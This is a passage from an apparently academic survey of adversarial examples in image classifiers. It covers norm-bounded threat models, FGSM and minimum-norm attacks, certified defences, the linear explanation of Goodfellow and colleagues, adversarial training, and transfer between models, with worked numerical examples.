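The earlier four-coordinate example shows what c does. The cat score led the dog score by 0.1, and the gradient of the dog score minus the cat score was g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4). If both scores are linear, the minimum lies at δ = (c/2)g as long as cat still leads. With c = 0.2, the lead falls only to 0.054, so the label stays the same. The lead reaches zero at c ≈ 0.43, where δ has a length of 0.147, the distance to the decision boundary. An attacker on a real network doesn't know this threshold, so the attack finds a suitable c by binary search, as Jordan and colleagues describe.

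An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation gives a distance for each image, whereas PGD shows only whether it succeeds at one chosen ε. An evaluator can use these distances to calculate accuracy at any limit. An image with a successful perturbation of length 0.3 counts as an error at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, but as correct at 0.25 unless a better search finds a perturbation of length 0.25 or less. To use such an attack under a strict threat model, Jordan and colleagues reject any result that falls outside the model.

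The Carlini–Wagner attack became well known for defeating defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. Earlier work had claimed that this defence cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks.

Evaluators now use both formulations. AutoAttack, the standard test in *RobustBench*, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the previous ones failed. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third minimises the norm of the perturbation, and the fourth needs no gradients. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks for the same purpose.

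### Labels without a human check

An evaluator needs the correct label to count an error. People have labelled the original test images, but nobody could label every image in a norm ball, so evaluators assume that a change within ε never alters the label. Gilmer and colleagues call this assumption *label propagation*. It allows a computer to generate and score altered images without human help, which adversarial training requires because it generates new images throughout training. Researchers chose the values of ε in *RobustBench* to be small enough for the assumption to hold.

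The assumption that the label stays the same can fail even inside the ball, as Tramèr and colleagues objected in 2020. On MNIST, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 0.3. If a digit is so faint that its pixels have the value 0.25 on a background of 0, an attacker can erase it by subtracting 0.25 from each of those pixels, and the old label is no longer correct. At a limit of 0.5, every pixel of every image can reach the same mid-grey, so the balls around a 3 and an 8 overlap and the assumption gives the grey image two labels. In such cases the evaluation wrongly counts a model as robust if it still predicts "3" after the 3 has been erased, and as fooled if its prediction changes.

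Many papers justify the norm limit by saying that people will not notice the perturbation. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) both give reasons of this kind. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested this with pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. The table gives the share of pairs that participants judged different. The ℓ2 limits assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

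| Norm | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2/255: 7% | 4/255: 11% | 8/255: 39% |
| ℓ2 | 2.4: 8% | 4.7: 12% | 9.4: 51% |

*RobustBench* uses a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, and few people noticed anything at that limit. At 8/255, the limit in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, they noticed more than a third of the changes. These percentages are only a rough guide to other image collections, because a change that is invisible on one kind of image may be visible on another.

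No single value of ε can make the ball match human perception. The ball would need a much larger ε to include the slight rotations and other small movements that people overlook, but a smaller one to exclude visible noise and changes of label. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of images that all lie at the same ℓ2 distance from one original, yet range from barely different to obviously damaged.

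### One number for every comparison

A limit such as "ℓ∞, 8/255" is fairly precise. The ball of radius ε around an image contains every smaller ball of the same norm around it, so a model that withstands a large ε also withstands every smaller one. Anyone can refute a claim of robustness for a particular image by finding one perturbation in the ball that makes the model misclassify it. Carlini and colleagues say that a fair test must stay within the claimed limit. If researchers claim that a defence resists ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, a small ℓ∞ perturbation that exceeds this ℓ2 limit is useful research but doesn't refute the claim.

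Results under different limits are much harder to compare. Fenaux and Kerschbaum looked at four attacks that transfer adversarial examples from substitute models to undefended ImageNet classifiers, with average success rates ranging from 19.14% to 93.48%. The most successful attack had an ℓ∞ limit of 10/256, and the least successful had a limit of 8/256. A third attack could completely rewrite 1,024 pixels, and the paper on the fourth did not give its limit. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suspected that better algorithms and different limits both contributed to the spread in success rates.

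Finding the worst perturbation in an ℓp ball is a precise problem, but it is NP-hard even for very small networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore rely on attacks, and a weak attack makes a defence look strong. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later papers showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported. One warning sign, which they call *hardness inversion*, is a model that appears more robust to a stronger attacker than to a weaker one. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so higher accuracy under the white-box attack means that this attack missed some perturbations that would have worked.

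A single robustness score also doesn't show how much accuracy a defence loses on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture and found that the robust models were less accurate on these images by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the ranking. Whether a defence is worth this loss depends on how often attacks happen. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

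### Proofs that no perturbation works

A model can be vulnerable even if an attack on it fails. A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the model's answer for a given input, so certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. The main methods of proof work especially well with norm balls.

Interval bounds rely on an ℓ∞ ball being a box, in which each coordinate ranges independently from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. This makes it easy to calculate the range of a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is its original value plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The method carries these ranges through the network layer by layer.

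Take x = (0.5, 0.3), ε = 0.1 and a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(2x₁ − x₂, 0),
h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9, 0).

Over the box, 2x₁ − x₂ is 0.7 ± 0.3, so h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.0. The sum in h₂ is −0.1 ± 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. If the cat score minus the dog score is h₁ − 3h₂, it can't fall below 0.4 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.1, which proves that the cat score is higher everywhere in the box.

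The method can also fail to certify a safe model. With h₁ − 5h₂, the lower bound becomes −0.1 and the proof fails, although the smallest value in the box is 0.3. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which occur at different corners of the box. Croce and colleagues note that certified methods often underestimate robustness considerably, especially when the model was not trained for them.

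Randomized smoothing suits the ℓ2 norm. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one and takes the most frequent answer. When an attacker adds δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. The most that this shift can change the vote depends only on its Euclidean length, whatever its direction and whatever the network. Suppose the winning class receives a share p of the votes, with p above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Then no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the safe radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. (In practice the defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.)

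Neither proof applies directly to rotation. A box that contains every slightly rotated image is too large for interval bounds to help much, and a smoothing certificate requires a fixed limit on the length of the change, which a rotation does not have.

These methods give researchers a good reason to study norm balls, but each guarantee covers only the set it was proved for. Researchers have had to develop certificates for one norm after another, and *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) extends them to measures with p below 1. Goodfellow, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), lists the failure to generalise across threat models as a weakness of certified defences. According to Fenaux and Kerschbaum, provable defences also require several orders of magnitude more computation per prediction, so most researchers have concentrated on defences without proofs.

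### How a toy problem became the standard

Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, report that he, Shlens and Szegedy intended ℓp perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. The three hoped that a solution would also work on harder problems. Clear rules made it easy to write follow-up papers, so the problem attracted a great deal of research. Their hope has not been met so far, because the best defences train directly on perturbations in the ℓp ball and give limited protection against others.

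Benchmarks then made the choice hard to abandon. According to its website, RobustBench would begin with ℓp norms because they were the most studied, and add other sets of perturbations later. A project update by Croce and colleagues in 2022 added new natural corruptions, but the rankings that Bunzel examined in 2026 still had only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attackers. Croce and colleagues also matched their threat models to the ones used to train the submitted models. This is fair to each defence because it tests the robustness claimed for it, but it also gives researchers who want to be ranked a strong reason to train on the same norm ball as everyone else.

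*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls the result a "standard" threat model whose application to real deployments remains unclear. Gilmer and colleagues had already looked for a real system whose attackers would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and they found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because viewers will tolerate it to see the fight. A spammer can design an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

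They also tested an MNIST network that nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. When the attacker could change the background by any amount, as long as the digit stayed intact, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle often caused an error too. The attacker needed a median of six attempts to find one, with no knowledge of the network.

The main reply to this criticism, which Croce and colleagues share, is that resistance to small additive changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. An attacker allowed to make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails inside the ball also fails against the less restricted attacker. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about robustness than failing it, as the MNIST experiment shows.

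The reply depends on the attacker being able to set each input value, and on the ball being small enough to preserve the label. Someone who uploads an image file to a vision-language model controls every pixel, but someone who tampers with a paper ballot has to make a perturbation that survives printing and scanning. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) tests six kinds of norm limit on ballot classifiers and treats which works best in print as an open question. In network intrusion, attackers can't see the model's gradients or adjust the input features freely. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients to evade detection. An intrusion detector that fails the additive test may therefore still be safe from the attackers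 it faces.

Goodfellow agreed that the norm ball "is not the real game" but defended a narrower case for it. In a passage of the 2018 paper giving his own view, he argued that the number of errors near an input matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find them. FGSM perturbations take up no volume in the input space, just as a few points take up no area on a page. Yet they cause errors in most undefended models with very high probability, and an attacker can find them with one gradient calculation per image.

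## The linear argument for a linear classifier

Szegedy and colleagues gave the earliest explanation for why deep networks that did well on new test images failed on altered images that looked the same. They suggested that adversarial examples might be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every test image, much as rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. They described these examples as "pockets" that take up almost no space, so random sampling around an image would rarely find them.

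Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the analogy with a classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It misclassifies every rational number and no others. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier is perfect on a random test set. It correctly labels √2 = 1.41421356… as positive. If an attacker cuts the number off after eight decimals, the result is rational and the classifier labels it negative, although the input changed by less than 0.00000001.

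The analogy doesn't explain why training would give a network such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had described a deep network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input, and later researchers took this to be the group's explanation for the pockets. The group's own experiments counted against that explanation, because the linear classifiers they tested also failed. A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary and gives the same label everywhere on each side, so it has no pockets.

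Goodfellow and colleagues, who shared two authors with the earlier paper, therefore began with linear models.

### Four premises

Their argument is only a paragraph long. It rests on four premises:

1. If every coordinate changes by less than the precision of the input, the classifier's answer should stay the same.
2. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of n weights and b is a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class.
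3. The attacker can move each coordinate up or down independently, by up to ε.
4. The average size of a weight, m, does not shrink as the number of inputs n grows.

Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, whatever the input was. The gradient of the score is w, so the attacker's best choice is the sign step, δ = ε·sign(w), which raises the score by

ε‖w‖₁ = εmn.

(The original paper prints the perturbation as sign(w), without the ε. This is a slip, since εmn requires it, and Tanay and Griffin restore it when they quote the passage.)

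By the fourth premise, εmn grows in proportion to n, while no coordinate moves by more than ε. With enough inputs, changes that are individually too small to matter can therefore reverse the classification. Tanay and Griffin dispute how much follows from this premise, because the ordinary score w·x can grow just as fast. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded only that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Tanay and Griffin later described linear classifiers that have no adversarial examples, which is compatible with that conclusion.

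Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear model responds only to the part of an image that lines up with its weights, so a faint pattern that lines up perfectly can outweigh a much stronger one that does not.

The premise about precision differs from the other three because it concerns how a classifier *ought* to behave. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not depend on such detail. Taken literally, the premise covers very few attacks, because if every change to an 8-bit image is smaller than half a 1/255 step, saving the file again rounds the changes away and restores the original.

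For the handwritten digits of MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, which is about 64 steps. They argued that these images are essentially binary, since each pixel records either ink or no ink. Changing a pixel by 0.25 leaves it closer to its original value, 0 for blank or 1 for ink, than to the other. People can still read the altered digits easily. This justifies ε by what a person can read rather than by what a sensor records. Tanay and Griffin call the choice of the ℓ∞ norm reasonable but arbitrary. They point out that changing one corner pixel by ε has the same ℓ∞ size as changing every pixel by ε, though the second change is far easier to see.

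### Aligned changes and random noise

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose that every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and that ε = 0.25. Each pixel can then change the score by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. If all the changes push the same way, the score moves by

0.0125 × 784 = 9.8.

If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change by tossing a coin, the average effect is zero and the standard deviation is

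0.0125 × √784 = 0.35.

The aligned change is larger by a factor of √n = 28. Both perturbations alter every pixel by 0.25, so they have the same ℓ∞ norm and Euclidean length.

In logistic regression, a score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98.2% for the positive class. Random signs typically leave that probability between 97.5% and 98.7%. The aligned attack lowers the score to −5.8 and the probability to 0.3%. Aligned changes of just over 0.10 per pixel, less than the full ε, are enough to bring the score below zero. With random signs at the full ε, the score would have to fall by more than 11 standard deviations to cross zero.

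With 3,072 inputs, as in CIFAR-10, and weights of the same size, the aligned change would be 38.4 and the random one about 0.69. In general, the ratio of the aligned change to the random one is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which reaches its maximum of √n only if all weights have the same magnitude. If 400 of the 784 pixels shared all the weight equally, the ratio would be 20.

The calculation also assumes that every pixel can be raised or lowered. If the threat model keeps values between 0 and 1, an attacker can't darken a pixel already at 0. In the example, if the image were all zeros and the classifier had equal numbers of positive and negative weights, the attacker could achieve only half of the 9.8.

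Szegedy and colleagues fooled a linear MNIST classifier with perturbations of average size 0.062. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the classifier misclassified 5.0% of images, no more than on its unaltered training data, and with noise of 0.3 it misclassified 15.6%. A perturbation aligned with the weights moves a linear score √n times as far as a typical random perturbation of the same Euclidean length, however the weights are distributed. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so random noise would need a size of roughly 28 × 0.062 ≈ 1.7 to have a comparable effect. One flat boundary in a high-dimensional space would therefore explain why random sampling failed to find adversarial examples, a failure that had seemed to suggest they lie in rare pockets.

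Random noise should therefore also be a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training, because its expected effect on the score is zero and it often makes an image easier to classify. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a maxout network, a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. FGSM with ε = 0.25 fooled an ordinarily trained network on 89.4% of MNIST images. It fooled a network trained with a random change of +ε or −ε at each pixel on 86.2%, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε on 90.4%.

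### Threes against sevens

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the argument on a logistic regression model for telling MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they applied FGSM with ε = 0.25.

The attack on this model uses a single pattern, the signs of the weights. The attacker adds ε times this pattern to every digit of one class and subtracts it from every digit of the other. Because the sign step is the exact worst case here, the result also shows that all but 1% of the digits were either within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25 from the decision boundary or already misclassified.

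Softmax regression, a linear model for all ten digits, did no better. It computes one linear score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. It misclassified 99.9% of the digits under the same attack, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

These results show that a model without hidden layers can be accurate and still fail almost completely under aligned changes. They don't test the premise about growing n, because every image had 784 pixels. Tanay and Griffin note that people can easily see these perturbations, unlike the ones that fool deep networks on photographs.

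### Training a linear model against the attack

Adversarial training usually requires an attack on every training example at every step. For logistic regression, a formula can replace the attack.

Let the label y be 1 or −1, and define the *margin* as M = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the model is right. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), which falls as the margin rises. The attacker wants the smallest possible margin and so chooses δ = −yε·sign(w). This lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ for either label. The worst-case loss is therefore

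log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

and adversarial training minimises its average over the training data. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, derive the same loss and point out that more elaborate attacks can't improve on FGSM here. The version that Goodfellow and colleagues print also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y. That is correct for y = 1, but for y = −1 it would make the attack reduce the loss.

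The same reasoning works for other norms. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any convex loss that never increases with the margin M, the worst-case perturbation lowers M by ε times the dual norm of w. An ℓ2 attacker, for example, lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles *ℓ1 weight decay*, a common technique that discourages large weights by adding λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, where λ is a fixed coefficient. That added penalty applies in full however well the model is doing. Adversarial training instead puts ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss function, so its effect can fade away as the model improves.

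The earlier example, with ‖w‖₁ = 784 × 0.05 = 39.2 and ε = 0.25, shows the difference. The last column of the table gives how fast the adversarial loss rises with ‖w‖₁ for a fixed original margin.

| Original margin | Margin under attack | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss | Rise in loss per unit of ‖w‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −5.8 | 0.018 | 5.80 | 0.249 |
| 9.8 | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
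| 15 | 5.2 | below 0.000001 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

Under weight decay, every entry in the last column would be λ. In adversarial training, an image with a margin of 15 has almost no effect on the weights, because the attack can no longer change its predicted label.

Scaling up the weights doesn't by itself remove the penalty. Doubling w and b doubles the original margin, but it also doubles the attack's effect on it. Under attack, the margin of the image in the last row would go from 5.2 to 10.4, and that of the image in the first row from −5.8 to −11.6. The penalty fades only for images farther than ε from the boundary. If the model can't place most of its training images that far away, the penalty persists, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training then makes an already poor fit worse.

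Weight decay overestimates the attacker further when there are more than two classes, because it penalises each class's weights as if the attacker could perturb each score separately. Suppose two classes have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ℓ1 norms add up to 4, as if an attacker could move the two scores by a total of 4ε. But a perturbation within the limit can move them by a total of at most 2ε. For example, (ε, ε) moves the first score by 2ε and leaves the second unchanged.

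When Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. But weight decay on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training data. Smaller coefficients did not improve performance on new data.

Adversarial training and an ℓ1 penalty can be much closer in linear regression, where the model predicts a number. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2023 paper compares ℓ∞ adversarial training with the Lasso, which is linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty, on medical data from 442 diabetes patients. As the strength of each method varied, the fitted coefficients followed almost the same paths. But when a model has more parameters than data points, adversarial training fits the training data exactly for every ε below some threshold, whereas the Lasso approaches an exact fit only as its penalty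 goes to zero.

### Why the argument favours additive attacks

The total εmn is a sum with one term for each coordinate, and an attacker can reach it only by choosing the sign of the perturbation in every coordinate. An additive attack within an ℓ∞ ball allows this, but an attack that rotates and shifts an image can choose only three numbers, an angle and two shifts.

Suppose a slight rotation changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.25, with increases and decreases unrelated to the signs of the weights. The attacker can choose only which way to rotate the image. With weights of size 0.05, the score typically changes by about 0.35, as it does for random noise. If horizontal and vertical shifts were each as effective as the rotation, choosing the best direction for all three would gain about 0.84 on average, less than a tenth of the 9.8 gained by choosing the sign of each pixel's change separately.

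Goodfellow and colleagues report that "rotating x by a small angle" towards the gradient reliably fools networks. This rotation turns the input vector in its 784-dimensional space, which can change every pixel value separately and leaves the digit upright.

The argument requires many independent choices, so it also applies to some extent to flow fields, which have two adjustable numbers per pixel. It does not explain why Engstrom and colleagues' rotations and shifts succeed, which can move the picture so far that many pixel values change by much more than a small ε.

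## Extending the linear argument to deep networks

The argument so far covers only models whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues extended it to deep networks by adding the premise that engineers have chosen networks that behave nearly linearly because they are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, is made of linear pieces, as is a maxout unit. LSTMs, which process sequences, are also trainable because they behave nearly linearly. A sigmoid unit maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. Its curve is almost flat at both ends, where the unit passes back almost no gradient, so engineers tune sigmoid networks to stay in the steep middle, which is close to a straight line.

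If deep networks behave almost linearly, a perturbation calculated as though the network were linear should fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because models that are easy to optimize are also easy to perturb.

### From weights to an input gradient

In a ReLU network, the input gradient takes the place of the weight vector w. The two-unit network used earlier for interval bounds shows how. Its units are

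h₁ = max(2x₁ − x₂, 0),
h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9, 0),

and its score is h₁ − 5h₂. At x = (0.5, 0.3), the first unit is on and the second is off, so the score near x is exactly 2x₁ − x₂, or 0.7 at x itself. The gradient is (2, −1). To lower the score with ε = 0.1, the sign step is (−0.1, 0.1). The linear formula predicts a drop of 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the score does fall to 0.4.

However, the lowest score in the box is 0.3, at (0.6, 0.4), where the second unit switches on. That unit does not contribute to the gradient at x. Near-linearity therefore means that units switching between x and the perturbed input have little effect on the output.

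For a network with thousands of units, the same reasoning leads to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, FGSM raises the loss by an estimated ε‖g‖₁, which corresponds to εmn in the linear case. FGSM needs only one gradient, so it takes far less computation than the L-BFGS attack of 2013.

### The experiments of 2014

The table gives the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues reported under FGSM and, where they gave it, each model's average confidence in its wrong answers.

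| Model | Data | ε | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| MP-DBM, a generative model | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The deep maxout network was wrong slightly less often than softmax regression, but it was more confident when it was wrong. The CIFAR-10 limit applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8/255 of later benchmarks. The generative model and the averaged networks tested rival ideas. A model of the data itself might have recognised strange inputs, and averaging might have cancelled out the quirks of single networks, but neither helped much.

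In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, mislabelled a photograph of a panda after a sign step with ε = 0.007. This is the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, measured on the numerical scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM's success with so little computation as evidence of linearity. This evidence is indirect, because a single step can also succeed on a curved loss. In the earlier four-coordinate example with mild curvature, the loss still rose by 0.10, compared with a linear estimate of 0.12. Their earlier finding that training on random noise gives almost no protection against FGSM also fits the linear explanation.

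"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots a maxout network's ten class scores, before the softmax, for one image of a 4 as ε varies. The scores were "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. The scores must be piecewise linear along any straight line because a maxout network only adds, multiplies by constants and takes maxima. The useful observation is the stability of the wrong answers, though it comes from a single image. Later researchers measured linearity more systematically.

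Near-linearity is a habit of trained networks and not a limit on what they can compute. A linear model can't be constant around each training image and still give different images different scores. A network with a large enough hidden layer can, because it can approximate any function closely. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss after a fresh FGSM step. Its error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its wrong answers still had an average confidence of 81.4%. With a larger network, the error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.782%. (Networks trained on single-step examples can still fail against stronger attacks.)

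### A network that is far from linear

If near-linearity causes the errors, a strongly nonlinear model should avoid them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre μ. In a simple version, the confidence that an image belongs to a class is

exp(−β‖x − μ‖₂²),

where β sets how fast confidence falls with distance. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves further in the right direction, while an RBF unit's response fades to zero in every direction.

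Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A single RBF unit with β = 1/18, whose confidence at distance d from its centre is e^(−d²/18), can show a similar drop. For an image at distance 3, its confidence is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of up to 0.25 × √784 = 7, so it could move the image to distance 9, where confidence is e^(−4.5), or 1.1%.

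Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "resistant", and "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. On the usual definition, which counts misclassifications, the RBF network is not resistant, because it misclassified more than half of the attacked digits. Its low confidence is still a useful warning. Its confidence on these mistakes averaged 1.2%, so at most 12% of them could have had a confidence of 10% or more. A system that refused to answer below 10% would therefore have avoided at least 88% of them.

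It is less clear how much of this is due to nonlinearity. Softmax makes the ten class probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is never below 10%, and a confidence of 1.2% is possible only because the RBF network has no such constraint. The output layer also mattered in an experiment with images of random noise. A maxout network with a softmax output assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases. With ten independent sigmoid outputs instead, the share fell to 68%, and for the RBF network it was zero.

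FGSM is also a weak test of a model whose gradient almost vanishes far from its centres. Biggio and colleagues had run into the same problem in their PDF experiment. An attacker who wanted the model to make confident mistakes would try to move a digit towards the centre of another class, but FGSM takes only one step along the sign of the gradient and doesn't search for such a change.

RBF units also generalise poorly, because they tolerate little variation in how an object appears. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model nonlinear enough to resist perturbation had high training error. This agrees with their claim that models that are easier to train are more vulnerable, but the failures could equally be due to the training methods of the time.

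### Why one perturbation fools several models

Much of the linear explanation's appeal was that it accounted for why adversarial examples transfer between models, which the idea that they lie in rare pockets could not explain. On the linear view, a perturbation can fool a model as long as it has a positive dot product with the model's gradient and is long enough.

The earlier classifier with 784 weights of size 0.05 shows how much agreement is needed. At ε = 0.25, the sign step moved its score by 9.8. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first classifier's at only 75% of the pixels. The matching pixels move its score in the intended direction and the others move it in the opposite direction, so the score moves by 9.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 4.9, enough to reverse a score of 4. With 60% agreement, the score would move by only 1.96, and the attack would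 fail.

To explain why separately trained models make the same errors, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. Because learning algorithms generalise, different samples of the data should lead to similar weights, and models would then tend to assign the same wrong class. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and ran two shallow models on the ones it misclassified.

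| | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the maxout network's wrong answer | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Gave any wrong answer (implied by the other two rows) | about 65% | about 29% |
| Agreed with the maxout network when both were wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement, so 84.6% is strong evidence that the deep network and the linear model have something in common. The hypothesis also predicts the lower figure for the RBF network, but 54.3% is still high for a model chosen because it is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the RBF network agreed with softmax regression about as often (53.6%) and inferred that it has a strong linear component. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike. Almost any classifier, linear or not, is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0. Separating the two explanations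 would require knowing how often the models agree on their ordinary mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the errors that models share.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues measured how broad the shared region is. Suppose the loss is linear and the attacker can use a perturbation five times as long as the one needed along the gradient. Then any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 1/5 will work. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 25 of these directions can be mutually perpendicular, and a set of 25 can be found.

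On MNIST, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled one fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. These results are strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space. For two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the average number of directions was only 15 for the first network, and only 2 of these also fooled the second.

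In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues took the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST and moved each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class, along the line between the two averages. This method needed no source model.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
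| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A direction calculated from the data alone can fool both linear and deep models. The convolutional network again shared the least with the other models. This fits the accompanying theorem, which requires a model's hidden layers to roughly preserve the direction between the class averages, a condition the convolutional network did not meet.

Tramèr and colleagues then built a case in which transfer fails. They altered two central pixels in each digit so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this difference, but a quadratic model can, because the sign of the pixels' product distinguishes the two digits. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still vulnerable, but perturbations that fooled one did not fool the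 other. Transfer therefore depends on what models learn from the data, which can differ even between two accurate, vulnerable models.

### Larger networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested the explanation in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using five ImageNet classifiers and 100 images that all five classified correctly. They found that the gradients of different models were almost perpendicular, and concluded that the 2014 account of transfer, in which a perturbation lines up with the weights of several models, does not hold for ImageNet.

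Yet the examples did transfer when the perturbations were large. Perturbations made for one network, averaging about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale, cut the other networks' accuracy to between 5% and 39%. With random noise of the same size, accuracy was at least 66%. Perturbations of about 1.2 to 1.6 always fooled the network they were made for, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of those images correctly.

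The linear account can partly explain this. If a perturbation has to be about twenty times longer to fool a second linear model, the two models' gradients need a cosine of only about 1/20. Perturbations of this size could therefore still transfer between models with nearly perpendicular gradients, though such gradients would be much less alike than "similar weights" suggests.

Other observations fit the linear explanation less well. Liu and colleagues moved away from an image along VGG-16's gradient and recorded ResNet-152's predictions. The predicted label switched between right and wrong several times before it stayed wrong, although a straight line can cross a linear boundary only once. In a plane through another image, they found a small hole of wrong predictions inside VGG-16's correct region, with no counterpart in the other models. The hole resembles the pockets in the account that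 the linear explanation was meant to replace, and they suggest that such holes help explain why small perturbations transfer poorly.

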